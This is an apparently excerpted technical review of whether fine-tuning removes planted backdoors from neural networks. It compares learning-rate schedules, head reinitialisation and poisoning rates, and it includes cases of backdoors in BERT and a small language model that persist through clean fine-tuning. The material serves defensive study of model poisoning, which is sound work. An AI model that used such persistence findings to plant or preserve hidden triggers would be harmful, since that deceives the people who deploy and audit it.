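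*Fine-Pruning* fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the original training used. A model that has settled at one rate is already in a minimum flat enough to be stable at that rate, and a lower rate is stable even in sharper minima. Fine-tuning at the lower rate therefore could not push the model out of that minimum through instability, at least if removing the poisoned examples left the curvature about the same.

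Instability depends on the curvature of the loss being minimised, and it contributes nothing below a learning rate of 2/c (0.02 in the example), however long training continues. In the disturbance argument above, damage depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss and builds up at any learning rate. The gradual fading that Sha and colleagues saw at 0.001 looks more like this accumulation than instability. Both processes could operate, with instability causing most of the damage at the highest rates.

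### Are backdoored models in sharper minima?

The best evidence that backdoored models are sharper than clean ones comes from Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*. They trained clean and backdoored versions of PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and calculated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues). Both were larger in the backdoored models. They also tracked four attacks during training. The backdoored models were not clearly sharper at first, but a marked difference appeared as clean accuracy and ASR approached their final levels. Karim and colleagues attribute the sharpness to having to fit both clean and poisoned data with the same weights.

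Using the same network and dataset, Lin and colleagues trained models for one epoch to do worse on clean data and recorded the gradient size at each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The gradients were larger in backdoored models than in clean ones. One would expect this if the clean loss rises more steeply around a backdoored model, although gradient size is not the same as curvature.

The claim that backdoored models end up in sharper minima rests on the measurements, because the theory doesn't establish it. Karim and colleagues prove a theorem about Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the gradient can change between points and therefore how large the curvature can be. The theorem gives a higher limit for a backdoored model's loss than for a clean model's, but the backdoored model's actual curvature could still be lower. For example, if the limits were 100 for the backdoored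 model and 50 for the clean one, the curvatures at the two solutions could be 30 and 40.

Even if the measurements hold generally, they don't show that sharpness makes a backdoor vulnerable to a high learning rate. The 2/η limit depends on the curvature of the clean loss, which the defender minimises, but Karim and colleagues calculated curvature on the training samples, which include poisoned ones. If much of the sharpness comes from the poisoned samples, the clean loss lacks it, and clean fine-tuning at a high rate could remain stable. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* also reports a rougher clean loss for a backdoored model, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

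It is also uncertain where the weights go after they leave a minimum. The steepest direction of the loss may have little to do with the trigger. If so, the weights could jump along it, and the model could lose some accuracy, recover it and still have its backdoor. Some flat minima have backdoors too.

Karim and colleagues go beyond correlation by trying to remove backdoors by making the model smoother. Their method fine-tunes on a small clean dataset with two extra terms, both based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. One term pushes the model towards a smoother region, and the other discourages changes to weights that matter for clean data. They added the second because the first alone lowered clean accuracy. They report better results than earlier defences across 14 attacks. This supports smoothness as a useful target, but moving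 the model to a smoother region also moves it away from its original weights, and that distance alone may explain some of the backdoor removal.

They also write that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove strong attacks such as Blend and LF. Sha and colleagues removed both with a high enough learning rate, though they found these two the hardest to remove when they had little data. Whether an attack counts as resistant to fine-tuning evidently depends on the learning rate.

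A direct test of the sharp-minimum account would measure the curvature c of the clean loss in several backdoored models, use 2/c to predict the learning rate at which each becomes unstable, and check whether the backdoor disappears at that rate. Sha and colleagues did not measure curvature, so their sweep does not test the account directly.

### Giving a clean model the same treatment

High learning rates look less favourable in a recent experiment outside image classification. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after each possible action. A user downloads the world model and trains a controller inside it, for example to make a simulated robot walk. The attacker poisons only the world model, which maps any scene containing a red patch to one particular internal state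 and predicts that only the attacker's chosen action is safe there. The controller learns this from the simulated consequences, without seeing the patch during training.

In the walking task, the robot earned a return (its total score for an episode) of 961 without the patch and 42 with it. Riaño and colleagues then fine-tuned the poisoned world model on either all the clean data or a small amount, at three learning rates, and trained a new controller each time. They did the same with a world model that had never been poisoned. Each pair of numbers below gives the return without the patch and with it.

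| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned world model | Clean world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |
| Small | 0.0001 | 964 / 49 | 957 / 954 |
| Small | 0.001 | 959 / 120 | 890 / 865 |
| Small | 0.003 | 52 / 59 | 51 / 43 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the backdoor survived intact. At 0.003, the gap between the two conditions closed in both poisoned models, but with little data this was only because the robot could no longer walk at all. With the full data, the treated model still scored 648, about a third below its original return. Fine-tuning at this rate was destructive with or without a backdoor, since the same treatment reduced a clean world model's return from the 950s to 156 (last column).

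The clean model did much worse than the poisoned one, which is odd because there is no obvious reason for a backdoor to protect a model from a high learning rate. The table gives one value per cell with no measure of spread, so the most likely explanation is that results at this rate vary widely from run to run. If so, 648 may have been lucky, and a defender could not rely on getting a similar result.

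The clean control is necessary partly because the patch covers part of the scene, which may lower performance even in a model without a backdoor. In a second set of experiments, where the controller plans its actions by searching through simulated futures, a fine-tuned clean model reached its goal 81% of the time without the patch and 52% with it. After moderate fine-tuning, the poisoned model's success rate was 81% without the patch and 8% with it. If the effects add, the patch accounts for 29 of the 73 points lost and the backdoor for 44. In the walking task, the patch made almost no difference to clean models at the two lower learning rates, so nearly the whole gap there came from the backdoor.

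The other is the damage done by fine-tuning. Clean performance after treatment shows when a model has been ruined, as in the last row of the table, but it can't show whether a loss came from removing the backdoor or from the learning rate. A control, which is a clean model given the same treatment, can separate the two. If the clean model keeps its performance and the poisoned one loses some, the loss has something to do with the backdoor. If both lose performance, the treatment is too harsh for this kind of model, and a defender should look for a gentler one.

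These results do not overturn the ones from image classifiers. Super-fine-tuning left clean accuracy at about 94% on CIFAR-10, so general damage to the model cannot explain the low ASR. For the runs with little data, a matched clean model would still have helped show whether the peak learning rate of 0.3 was enough by itself to lower clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Riaño and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the amount of data, but they did not try returning to a low rate afterwards, the step in super-fine-tuning meant to restore ordinary performance. A world model damaged at a learning rate of 0.003 might recover under such a schedule, but that would not show that its backdoor would stay away. Sha and colleagues found that after a backdoor was removed from an image classifier, an attacker could put it back faster than into a clean model.

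## Training longer and on changing data

High learning rates can damage a model, so a defender might prefer to keep the rate low and train for longer, or to train on different clean data. Li and colleagues (not the Li who led the work on BERT) examined both options for image models that owners keep updating as conditions change, for example because a camera ages or dust collects on its lens. They proved a theorem about training for longer, then ran experiments in which the data changed as well.

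### A theorem for convex losses

Let θ_mix be the weights that minimise the mixed loss αL_p + (1 − α)L_D, and θ* the weights that minimise the clean loss L_D alone. According to the theorem, fine-tuning θ_mix on clean data from the original distribution brings the weights within a distance ε of θ* in

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

steps, where α is the poisoning rate. The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, which means that they curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, everywhere. That minimum curvature is σ_b for the clean loss and σ_p for the poison loss. The remaining constant, γ_p, is an upper limit on the curvature of the poison loss. The learning rate at step t has to be 1/(σ_b t), so it starts high and by step 100 is a hundredth of its first value.

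This table gives the number of steps for invented values of γ_p = 10, σ_b = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Poisoning rate α | Steps if σ_p = 1 | Steps if σ_p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.6 |

When the two minimum curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to the poisoning rate. With σ_p = 5, ten times as much poison takes about 7.4 times as many steps.

The formula comes from the distance between the clean loss's minimum, θ*, and the mixed loss's minimum, θ_mix. The clean gradient is zero at θ*, so the mixed gradient there is α∇L_p(θ*), and it falls to zero at θ_mix. Since the mixed loss has a curvature of at least ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b, its gradient grows at least that fast between the two points, so they are at most α‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b) apart. Li and colleagues replace the gradient's length, ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖, with γ_p and argue that T steps of training divide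 the starting distance by T.

That last step contains an error. *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011) gives the convergence rate, but its lemma bounds the squared distance, by 4G²/(σ_b²T), where G limits the size of the gradients. The distance therefore shrinks only as 1/√T, and halving ε takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many. The bound also does not depend on the starting point, because the proof bounds the squared distance at each step by 1 − 2/t times its previous value plus a noise term, and that factor is zero at the second step. The poisoning rate can then affect the bound only through G. Clean training still reaches θ*, but the proof does not establish that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo.

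### Why deep networks have no such guarantee

A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so the starting weights do not affect where training ends. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a way to delete data from a convex model, since fine-tuning on the remaining data with a suitable form of gradient descent removes all influence of the deleted data. Fine-tuning such a model on clean data would therefore erase a backdoor rather than merely suppress it, because the final weights would be those of a model that had never seen the poison.

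Now suppose the clean loss is ½a² and the backdoor depends on a second weight, b. Clean training moves a to zero and never changes b. Every point with a = 0 fits the clean data equally well, whether b is 0 (no backdoor) or 5 (a strong one). The clean loss has no curvature along b, so σ_b is zero and the theorem does not apply.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises this idea. It defines the memorisation capacity of a class of models as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a model can memorise while still classifying the real data correctly. In its setting, an attacker can plant a backdoor exactly when this capacity is above zero for inputs with the trigger. So whenever the attack is possible, some model in the class classifies clean data correctly and also has the backdoor, and clean data alone cannot rule that model out.

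Assuming convexity also gives a misleading picture of how a network learns a backdoor. Suppose a model has a single weight w, a clean loss of ½w² and a poison loss of ½(w − 1)². At a poisoning rate of α, the mixed loss has its minimum at w = α, so poisoning 10% of the data moves the weight only 10% of the way from the clean optimum to the attacker's. But at the same rate, the networks that Li and colleagues poisoned from the start had an ASR of at least 99% and normal clean accuracy.

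Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that the solution a network reaches depends on where it starts. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then switched to the correct labels and plain stochastic gradient descent. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 56.0% on new ones, compared with 84.8% for a network that had started from random weights. The second stage changed the weights by about 20% of their overall size, just enough to fit the training set, compared with 95% from a random start. Random labels are arguably easier to erase than a backdoor, because the correct labels directly contradict them, while clean data never contradicts a backdoor.

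### Fifteen updates on drifting data

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on half the training pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. They used the other half for 15 successive updates, rotating the digits by another 4° or shifting the hue of the CIFAR-10 pictures by another 0.02 each time. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10 by the end. Each update normally lasted five epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. The attacks were BadNets, Blend and WaNet, usually at a poisoning rate of 10%. The results are averages over five models.

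The main measure is survivability, the number of clean updates during which the ASR stays above 50%. A backdoor with ASRs of 90%, 70%, 55% and 40% after its first four updates has a survivability of 3. The maximum is 14, because in some runs the attacker poisoned the first update instead of the original training data. A survivability of 0 means that the trigger works no more than half the time after one update, not that the backdoor is erased.

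All three backdoors faded over the updates while clean accuracy stayed level. Those planted during the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in the first update. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads a backdoor more widely through the network. It also gives the backdoor more time to form (40 epochs on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10), which probably leaves it with a lower loss. Conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones, and WaNet, the least visible, had the lowest survivability.

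As the poisoning rate rose from zero, survivability first increased, then decreased, and eventually reached zero for every attack on both datasets. The theorem, taken at face value, predicts a steady increase. Li and colleagues leave the cause of the decrease open. One possible reason is that at a minimum of the mixed loss, the clean gradient is α/(1 − α) times as long as the poison gradient, where α is the poisoning rate. That ratio is 0.01 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 0.11 at 10% and 1 at 50%, so a heavily poisoned model may have more left to correct on clean data. Li and colleagues did not require an ASR of 99% at the start of these particular runs, so some of the lightly poisoned backdoors may have been weak from the beginning. In other image experiments, low poisoning rates have made backdoors harder to remove.

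Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to 0 in every case, but at a constant 0.5, clean accuracy after 15 updates was only 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues then tried a slanted triangular schedule, in which the rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. With this schedule, survivability was 0 in most cases, and clean accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

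This suggests that raising and lowering the learning rate once may be enough, without the repeated cycles of super-fine-tuning, although a 50% threshold is a lenient test. The peak learning rate of 0.5 is also effectively more than five times the 0.1 that Sha and colleagues used, because Li and colleagues trained with momentum. Momentum carries 90% of each step over into the next, so a steady gradient eventually moves the weights about ten times as far per step as it would without momentum.

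Mild fine-tuning can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Neural Cleanse and a similar detector, TABOR, flag a model if its anomaly score is above 2. On CIFAR-10, models with a BadNets backdoor had an average Neural Cleanse score of 3.13 before any updates and 1.00 after one. Neural Cleanse also missed the other two backdoors, and TABOR caught only Blend. Both detectors look for a trigger that works almost every time, and a partly weakened backdoor doesn't have one. When Li and colleagues lowered the required success rate to 50%, clean models had an average Neural Cleanse score of 2.27, high enough to be falsely flagged.

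### More steps or different data

Each update adds training steps and changes the data, so the gradual decline in ASR does not show which of the two weakens the backdoor. Two other comparisons help separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of more steps by raising the number of epochs per update from 5 to 20, with the same data and learning rate. Survivability fell in most cases, but not by much considering that training had quadrupled, and they describe the approach as inefficient and unstable. They also tested the effect of drift by varying how far each update rotated or recoloured the pictures, with the number of steps fixed. Larger changes made the network lose its backdoor faster, probably because a model makes new mistakes on altered pictures, which raises the clean loss and makes the gradients grow again.

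Neither comparison isolates the effect of fresh data, meaning new pictures of the same kind. Li and colleagues appear to have transformed the same half of the training set at every update, so after the first update the network saw old pictures at new angles or in new colours. A proper test would leave out the drift and compare training on new pictures with training for the same number of steps on repeated ones.

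Switching to a new task changes the data more than drift does. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as five successive tasks and planted a backdoor in the first. BadNets and two other standard attacks stopped working after two or three new tasks, even though the training method was designed to preserve earlier tasks. In the paper's example, the network at first labelled a picture of a dog containing the trigger as a cat, but later labelled it correctly, so it had evidently lost the backdoor while keeping its ability to recognise the dog. However, new tasks also add training steps, so this result does not separate the effect of changing the data from that of training longer either.

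*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows more directly that the kind of data matters. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a backdoor in how it classifies the sentiment of film reviews. After clean fine-tuning on mathematics and programming problems, the ASR was 67% and accuracy on the reviews was 81%. When the training also included clean reviews, the ASR was 100% and accuracy was 87.8%. Adding clean examples of the original task protected the backdoor, probably because it kept the weights shared by the task and the backdoor from changing. The paper's attack uses triggers selected to have gradients that align with those of clean training, so ordinary backdoors might get less protection. Still, defenders who mix in old data, a common way to preserve a model's abilities, may preserve the backdoor too.

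### When extra epochs stop helping

Extra epochs on a fixed clean set help less as the model fits that set better. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the correct class's score is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that class. An image classified correctly with 90% confidence has a gradient of 0.1, and one at 99.9% has a gradient of 0.001. Other things being equal, 100 epochs at the higher confidence move the weights about as far as one epoch at the lower. This may partly explain why a backdoor could survive 100 epochs at a small learning rate in the experiments by Sha and colleagues. Li and colleagues suggest that the weights may become trapped in a local minimum.

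Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured a similar slowdown in privacy research. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, they planted made-up examples in a speech recogniser's training data, removed them after 50,000 steps and continued training on the rest. They then measured how easily someone with access to the model could guess which examples it had seen, on a scale where each point lost makes guessing twice as hard. The score fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the removal (0.84 points per thousand steps) and to about 2 over the next 40,000 (about 0.09 points per thousand).

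Two of their other findings suggest that backdoors would fade more slowly than this. Models took longer to forget examples that they had seen more often, and at a poisoning rate of 10%, half of CIFAR-10 contains 2,500 pictures with the same trigger. An image network also took longer to forget examples seen shortly before a tenfold cut in the learning rate than those seen just after it, because the later steps were too small to overwrite them. Defenders who fine-tune at a lower learning rate than the original training, as in *Fine-Pruning*, create the same problem. Forgetting is also not guaranteed. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a clustering problem in which one early outlier determines how the algorithm groups the data, and no amount of later data changes the grouping.

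Some ordinary training techniques keep the weights changing for longer. In the random-label experiment by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, plain gradient descent stayed near its bad starting point despite a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150 epochs. Adding momentum raised accuracy on new pictures from 56.0% to 89.0%, almost the same as from a random start. Randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures raised it to 89.4%, probably because the network could no longer fit one fixed set of images. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, raised it to 83.2%. Weight decay might be especially useful against backdoors because it also shrinks weights that receive no gradient from clean data, including those of idle neurons. But Li and colleagues used momentum and weight decay in their updates, and training for 20 epochs instead of 5 still made little difference.

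The number of epochs after which training stops helping depends on the learning rate, the data and the backdoor, but a defender can watch for the point where the clean loss levels off. After that, more epochs at the same rate will probably achieve little, and raising the rate or changing the data is a better use of computing time.

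## Reinitialising the output layer

Once a model fits its clean data well, the gradients are small and further fine-tuning changes little. A defender can replace the classifier head with random weights to make the gradients large again without raising the learning rate. A ten-class model with a random head gives the correct label a probability of about 10%, so the gradient on that label's score has magnitude about 0.9, compared with 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. In ResNet-18, the head has 5,120 weights (512 features for each of ten classes) out of about 11 million, so replacing it leaves nearly all the learned weights unchanged.

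That may include the backdoor. Just after the reset, the model's predictions are random for every picture, triggered or not. It then relearns which features belong to class 0 from clean data. If the trigger still produces features typical of class 0, the new head will put triggered pictures in class 0 again, even though it was never trained on one.

### Four procedures

Min and colleagues compared four procedures, which differ in whether they reset the head and in which parts of the network they train.

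| Procedure | Head at the start | Head during training | Feature extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Original | Trained | Frozen |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Original | Trained | Trained |
| FT-init | Random | Trained | Trained |
| FE-tuning | Random | Frozen | Trained |

In FT-init, the new head can adapt quickly to the old features, after which the gradients shrink again and the extractor may have changed very little. FE-tuning prevents this by keeping the random head frozen, so the extractor has to move the features of each class until the head labels them correctly. Min and colleagues also tried freezing the original head and training only the extractor, but this did not change the features enough, presumably because they already suited that head.

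### The effect of the poisoning rate

The main comparison used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 2% of the training set (1,000 pictures) held back as clean data. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, SSBA (which uses a faint trigger that differs from picture to picture) and LC (the label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to class 0).

At a poisoning rate of 10% or more, both linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning worked. Probing brought the ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which was better than fine-tuning the whole network. At 5% or less, both failed, except against LC at 5%. A higher learning rate helped ordinary fine-tuning slightly against Blended but lowered clean accuracy too much. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

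| Procedure | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning | 15.1% | 91.8% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text reports larger average benefits from resetting the head: 77.7 points for FE-tuning over probing (75.8 according to the table) and 35.6 points for FT-init over ordinary fine-tuning (21.8 according to the table).

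On average, linear probing did not reduce ASR, while FE-tuning removed most of the backdoor effect but lowered accuracy by about three points. Results varied widely across attacks and poisoning rates. FT-init left BadNets with an ASR of 16.7% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 79.3% at 0.5%. FE-tuning brought BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 9% at both rates but left LC at 65.0% at the 1% rate and 22.2% at 0.5%. LC was thus easier to remove at the lower rate, contrary to the general trend, for unclear reasons.

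### Tangled features

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate by where triggered pictures lie in feature space. With heavy poisoning, triggered pictures form a separate cluster that the head can learn to treat differently from class 0, but with light poisoning they lie among the ordinary pictures of class 0. Min and colleagues call the features in the second case entangled and argue that the extractor has to change to remove the backdoor.

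Why probing must fail in an extreme case follows from the head being linear. Suppose a triggered picture's feature vector is exactly halfway between those of two ordinary class 0 pictures, A and B. Its score for each class is then halfway between theirs:

| Picture | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| Triggered | 4.5 | 2 |

Any head that gives class 0 the highest score for both A and B also gives it the highest score for the triggered picture. The same holds for any weighted average of class 0 features, so training the head cannot remove the backdoor without misclassifying real members of class 0.

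The other half of the explanation is weaker. If triggered features are separate from class 0, there is a head that ignores the trigger, but clean training may not find it. If the trigger works through features that are zero for every clean picture, the head weights for those features receive no gradient, as with the idle neurons in *Fine-Pruning*, and probing doesn't remove the backdoor. For probing to succeed as it did at 10%, triggered features must be separate from class 0 but still overlap with clean features enough for clean training to change the head weights they depend on.

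The main evidence for entanglement is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors on a flat page so that near neighbours tend to stay close together. Min and colleagues plotted the features of half the CIFAR-10 test set for models with the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate group, but at 1% they were mixed in with class 0. At 1%, they stayed mixed in after ordinary fine-tuning (ASR 82.4%) and FT-init (61.2%), but separated after FE-tuning (8.5%).

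The plots of the untreated models are useful evidence because both backdoors worked nearly every time but their features looked different. However, the plots cover only one attack, at two poisoning rates. Points that overlap in a plot can also be easy to separate in 512 dimensions, so the plots don't establish that a linear head couldn't tell triggered images from class 0. Training a linear classifier to separate the two using only their features would test this more directly. The plots of the treated models add less than they seem to. The head classifies images using only their features, so if it no longer puts triggered images in class 0, their features must lie outside the region it assigns to class 0.

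FE-tuning is better evidence because it is an intervention that forces the features to change, and the ASR falls when it is applied. It also worked fairly well on Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to prevent separation by using very little poison and giving some triggered training pictures their correct labels. The ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.0% to 10.3%, close to FE-tuning's average for other attacks. But forcing every class onto new features probably also moves the weights a long way, and according to the disturbance argument, this would weaken a backdoor whether or not its features were tangled.

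### Other datasets and networks

FT-init looks mediocre on CIFAR-10, poor on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and excellent on a large pretrained network. The table shows averages over poisoning rates of 5% or less. The last column gives clean accuracy with no treatment, after FE-tuning and after FT-init.

| Dataset | Network | ASR before | FE-tuning | FT-init | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
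| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 11.8% | 43.9% | 94.1 / 91.5 / 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 14.3% | 34.9% | 93.8 / 91.3 / 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-161 | 89.3% | 5.3% | 35.3% | 89.0 / 84.6 / 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 90.1% | 52.6% | 40.7% | 91.5 / 85.9 / 85.3% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 82.1% | 43.9% | 67.0% | 97.4 / 95.2 / 97.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Swin, pretrained | 95.4% | 0.01% | 1.9% | 85.2 / 71.5 / 80.4% |

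The set of attacks varies from row to row, partly because several attacks failed to plant a backdoor in Swin, an image transformer. The contrast is sharper if we compare only BadNets, Blended and SSBA at the same three poisoning rates. FT-init then leaves a mean ASR of 39.9% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 84.1% for ResNet-18 on GTSRB and 1.9% for Swin on Tiny-ImageNet. Swin's result on CIFAR-100 was similar, at 0.4%.

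On GTSRB, the ASR after both FE-tuning and FT-init rose as training continued, which Min and colleagues interpret as the model gradually recovering its old backdoor features. In a few cases, tuning made the backdoor stronger than it was originally. For SIG, whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, FT-init raised the ASR from 63.9% to 93.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.4%. A defender who saw a low ASR after a short run and then trained for longer to recover accuracy could bring the backdoor back.

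FE-tuning also lowers accuracy, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy fell by nearly 14 points, compared with five for FT-init. Min and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the frozen random head. FE-tuning's poor result on VGG19-BN may have to do with the several linear layers in that network's classifier. Their later method, Feature Shift Tuning, also failed there until they applied it to all of those layers.

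The success with Swin has several possible explanations, and the experiments don't separate them:

- Swin had learned its features from clean ImageNet pictures before the attack, so the backdoor may have been a thin addition to them. The ResNets learned their features and the backdoor together, from scratch.
- It is a transformer, and the other networks are convolutional.
- The clean set was 5% of the training data instead of 2%.
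- The learning rates were different. Min and colleagues planted the Swin backdoors at a rate of 0.001 and ran FT-init at 0.005, five times higher. For ResNet-18 they planted most backdoors at 0.1 and ran FT-init at 0.01, ten times lower.

The learning rate used to plant a backdoor may affect how easily FT-init removes it. WaNet was the only attack that Min and colleagues planted at a learning rate of 0.01 on ResNet-18, because it collapsed at higher ones. FT-init reduced its success rate to below 1% on CIFAR-10 at every poisoning rate. The backdoor wasn't weak to begin with, since its success rate had started at 96% when 5% of the data was poisoned. But WaNet also faded fastest in the experiments on drifting data, so its subtle trigger may be the reason instead.

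### New heads on downloaded models

Adapting a downloaded image model to a new task normally requires replacing its output layer, because the old one has the wrong classes. Sha and colleagues tested two versions of this replacement.

In the encoder setting, the user downloads a feature extractor without a head. The attack tested was BadEncoder, which trains the extractor to give any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as one chosen target picture. When an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 was adapted to the ten classes of STL10, training only the new classifier left an ASR of 99.8%. Training the whole model reduced it to 12.7% after one epoch, which is close to what a clean ten-class model would score if the test set included pictures of the target class. Whole-model training removed the backdoor almost immediately for every pair of datasets. However, the attack was unreliable. When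 an encoder trained on STL10 was adapted to CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.2% even when only the classifier was trained.

ASR is high with a frozen encoder for the same reason that linear probing fails. A new head learns to map the target picture's features to a class, and the trigger still produces those features. Gu and colleagues also froze the convolutional layers of their traffic-sign detector, and part of their backdoor survived.

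In the transfer setting, Sha and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-100 classifiers, replaced the head and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Since the attacker's class no longer existed, they counted the attack as successful if the model put all triggered pictures in any single class. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, conventional fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 94.5% to 37.8% after one epoch and 22.1% after 100. Super-fine-tuning lowered it to 9.6% within three epochs, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. It also generally gave better accuracy on the new task. After 100 epochs, a model attacked with Inputaware classified 93.7% of clean pictures correctly with super-fine-tuning, compared with 89.8% with conventional fine-tuning.

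Sha and colleagues conclude that ordinary adaptation removes nearly all encoder backdoors at no extra cost. The Red Alarm experiments by Zhang and colleagues contradict this as a general rule. Their attack, NeuBA, also works on the features and ties each trigger to a fixed output vector. They added a random head and trained the whole model on clean data for a new task, and the ASR stayed between 92% and 100% for BERT and at 100% for two image networks, VGGNet and ViT. (These are averages over five random seeds, but they seem to count only the most successful trigger for each label, so a typical trigger would do somewhat worse.)

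In their experiments, the head's random initialisation affected which label the attacker got. The head has to give some label to the trigger's fixed vector, and no clean example determines which, so the same trigger could produce "positive" with one random seed and "negative" with another. The attack gets around this by planting six triggers with very different vectors, so that at least one will probably produce the label the attacker wants.

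Here too, the results correspond to the learning rates. This table covers experiments in which researchers added a new head and trained the whole network. The third column gives the learning rate used for fine-tuning divided by the rate used to plant the backdoor.

| Experiment | Attack | Ratio of rates | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, Swin on Tiny-ImageNet | Three attacks | 5 | 1.9% |
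| Min and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 1 | 0.7% |
| Sha and colleagues, encoder | BadEncoder | 1 | 12.7% |
| Sha and colleagues, transfer to CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1 | 22.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, BERT | NeuBA | 0.4 | 92–100% |
| Min and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | All except WaNet | 0.1 | 52.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, VGGNet | NeuBA | 0.1 | 100% |

Backdoors mostly disappeared when the learning rate for fine-tuning was at least as high as the one used to plant them, and often survived at a lower rate. The sharp-minimum account predicts something like this, since a model trained at a high rate has already reached a point that is stable at that rate. But the rows also differ in attack, network, data and length of training. NeuBA was less reliable on networks with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations), which ResNets have and plain VGGNet lacks, so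 the network may explain part of the pattern. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, one could plant the same backdoor at several rates and fine-tune each model identically.

### Does light poisoning make a backdoor easier to erase?

The convex theorem of Li and colleagues, taken at face value, implies that it does. Min and colleagues found the reverse.

Backdoors can survive linear probing even though it is nearly the theorem's setting, so the non-convexity of deep networks can't be the whole explanation. With the features fixed, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the head's weights, and weight decay makes it strongly convex, so enough clean training at a suitable learning rate leads to the best head for clean data. But that head can have the backdoor too. The feature extractor was trained on poisoned pictures, and if it places triggered pictures among those of class 0, the best clean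 head will label them as class 0.

Li and colleagues' experiments partly agree with Min and colleagues, since survivability fell to zero at high poisoning rates. Some lightly poisoned backdoors also faded quickly, but they may have been weak from the start. For example, SSBA at a poisoning rate of 0.5% began with an attack success rate of 50.2%, which fell to 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

It is less clear why heavy poisoning should separate the features. At a rate of 10%, CIFAR-10 contains about as many triggered pictures as real members of class 0, which may be enough for the network to learn the trigger as a separate category. With 250 triggered pictures, the network may more easily reuse the features of class 0. Another explanation doesn't require entanglement. A heavily poisoned model can have larger gradients on clean data, as the mixed loss suggests, so training on clean data would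 change it more.

### Why one group succeeded where the other failed

Sha and colleagues titled their paper *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need*, while Min and colleagues write that ordinary fine-tuning completely fails at low poisoning rates. The two groups ran very different experiments.

| CIFAR-10 experiments | Sha and colleagues, super-fine-tuning | Min and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
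| Poisoning rate | 10% | 0.5% to 20% |
| Clean pictures | 50,000 (5,000 to 10,000 in smaller tests) | 1,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.1 (0.3 in some small tests) | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Rate used to plant the backdoor | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| ASR for Blended afterwards | 8.1% | Low at 10% poisoning, 82.4% at 1% |

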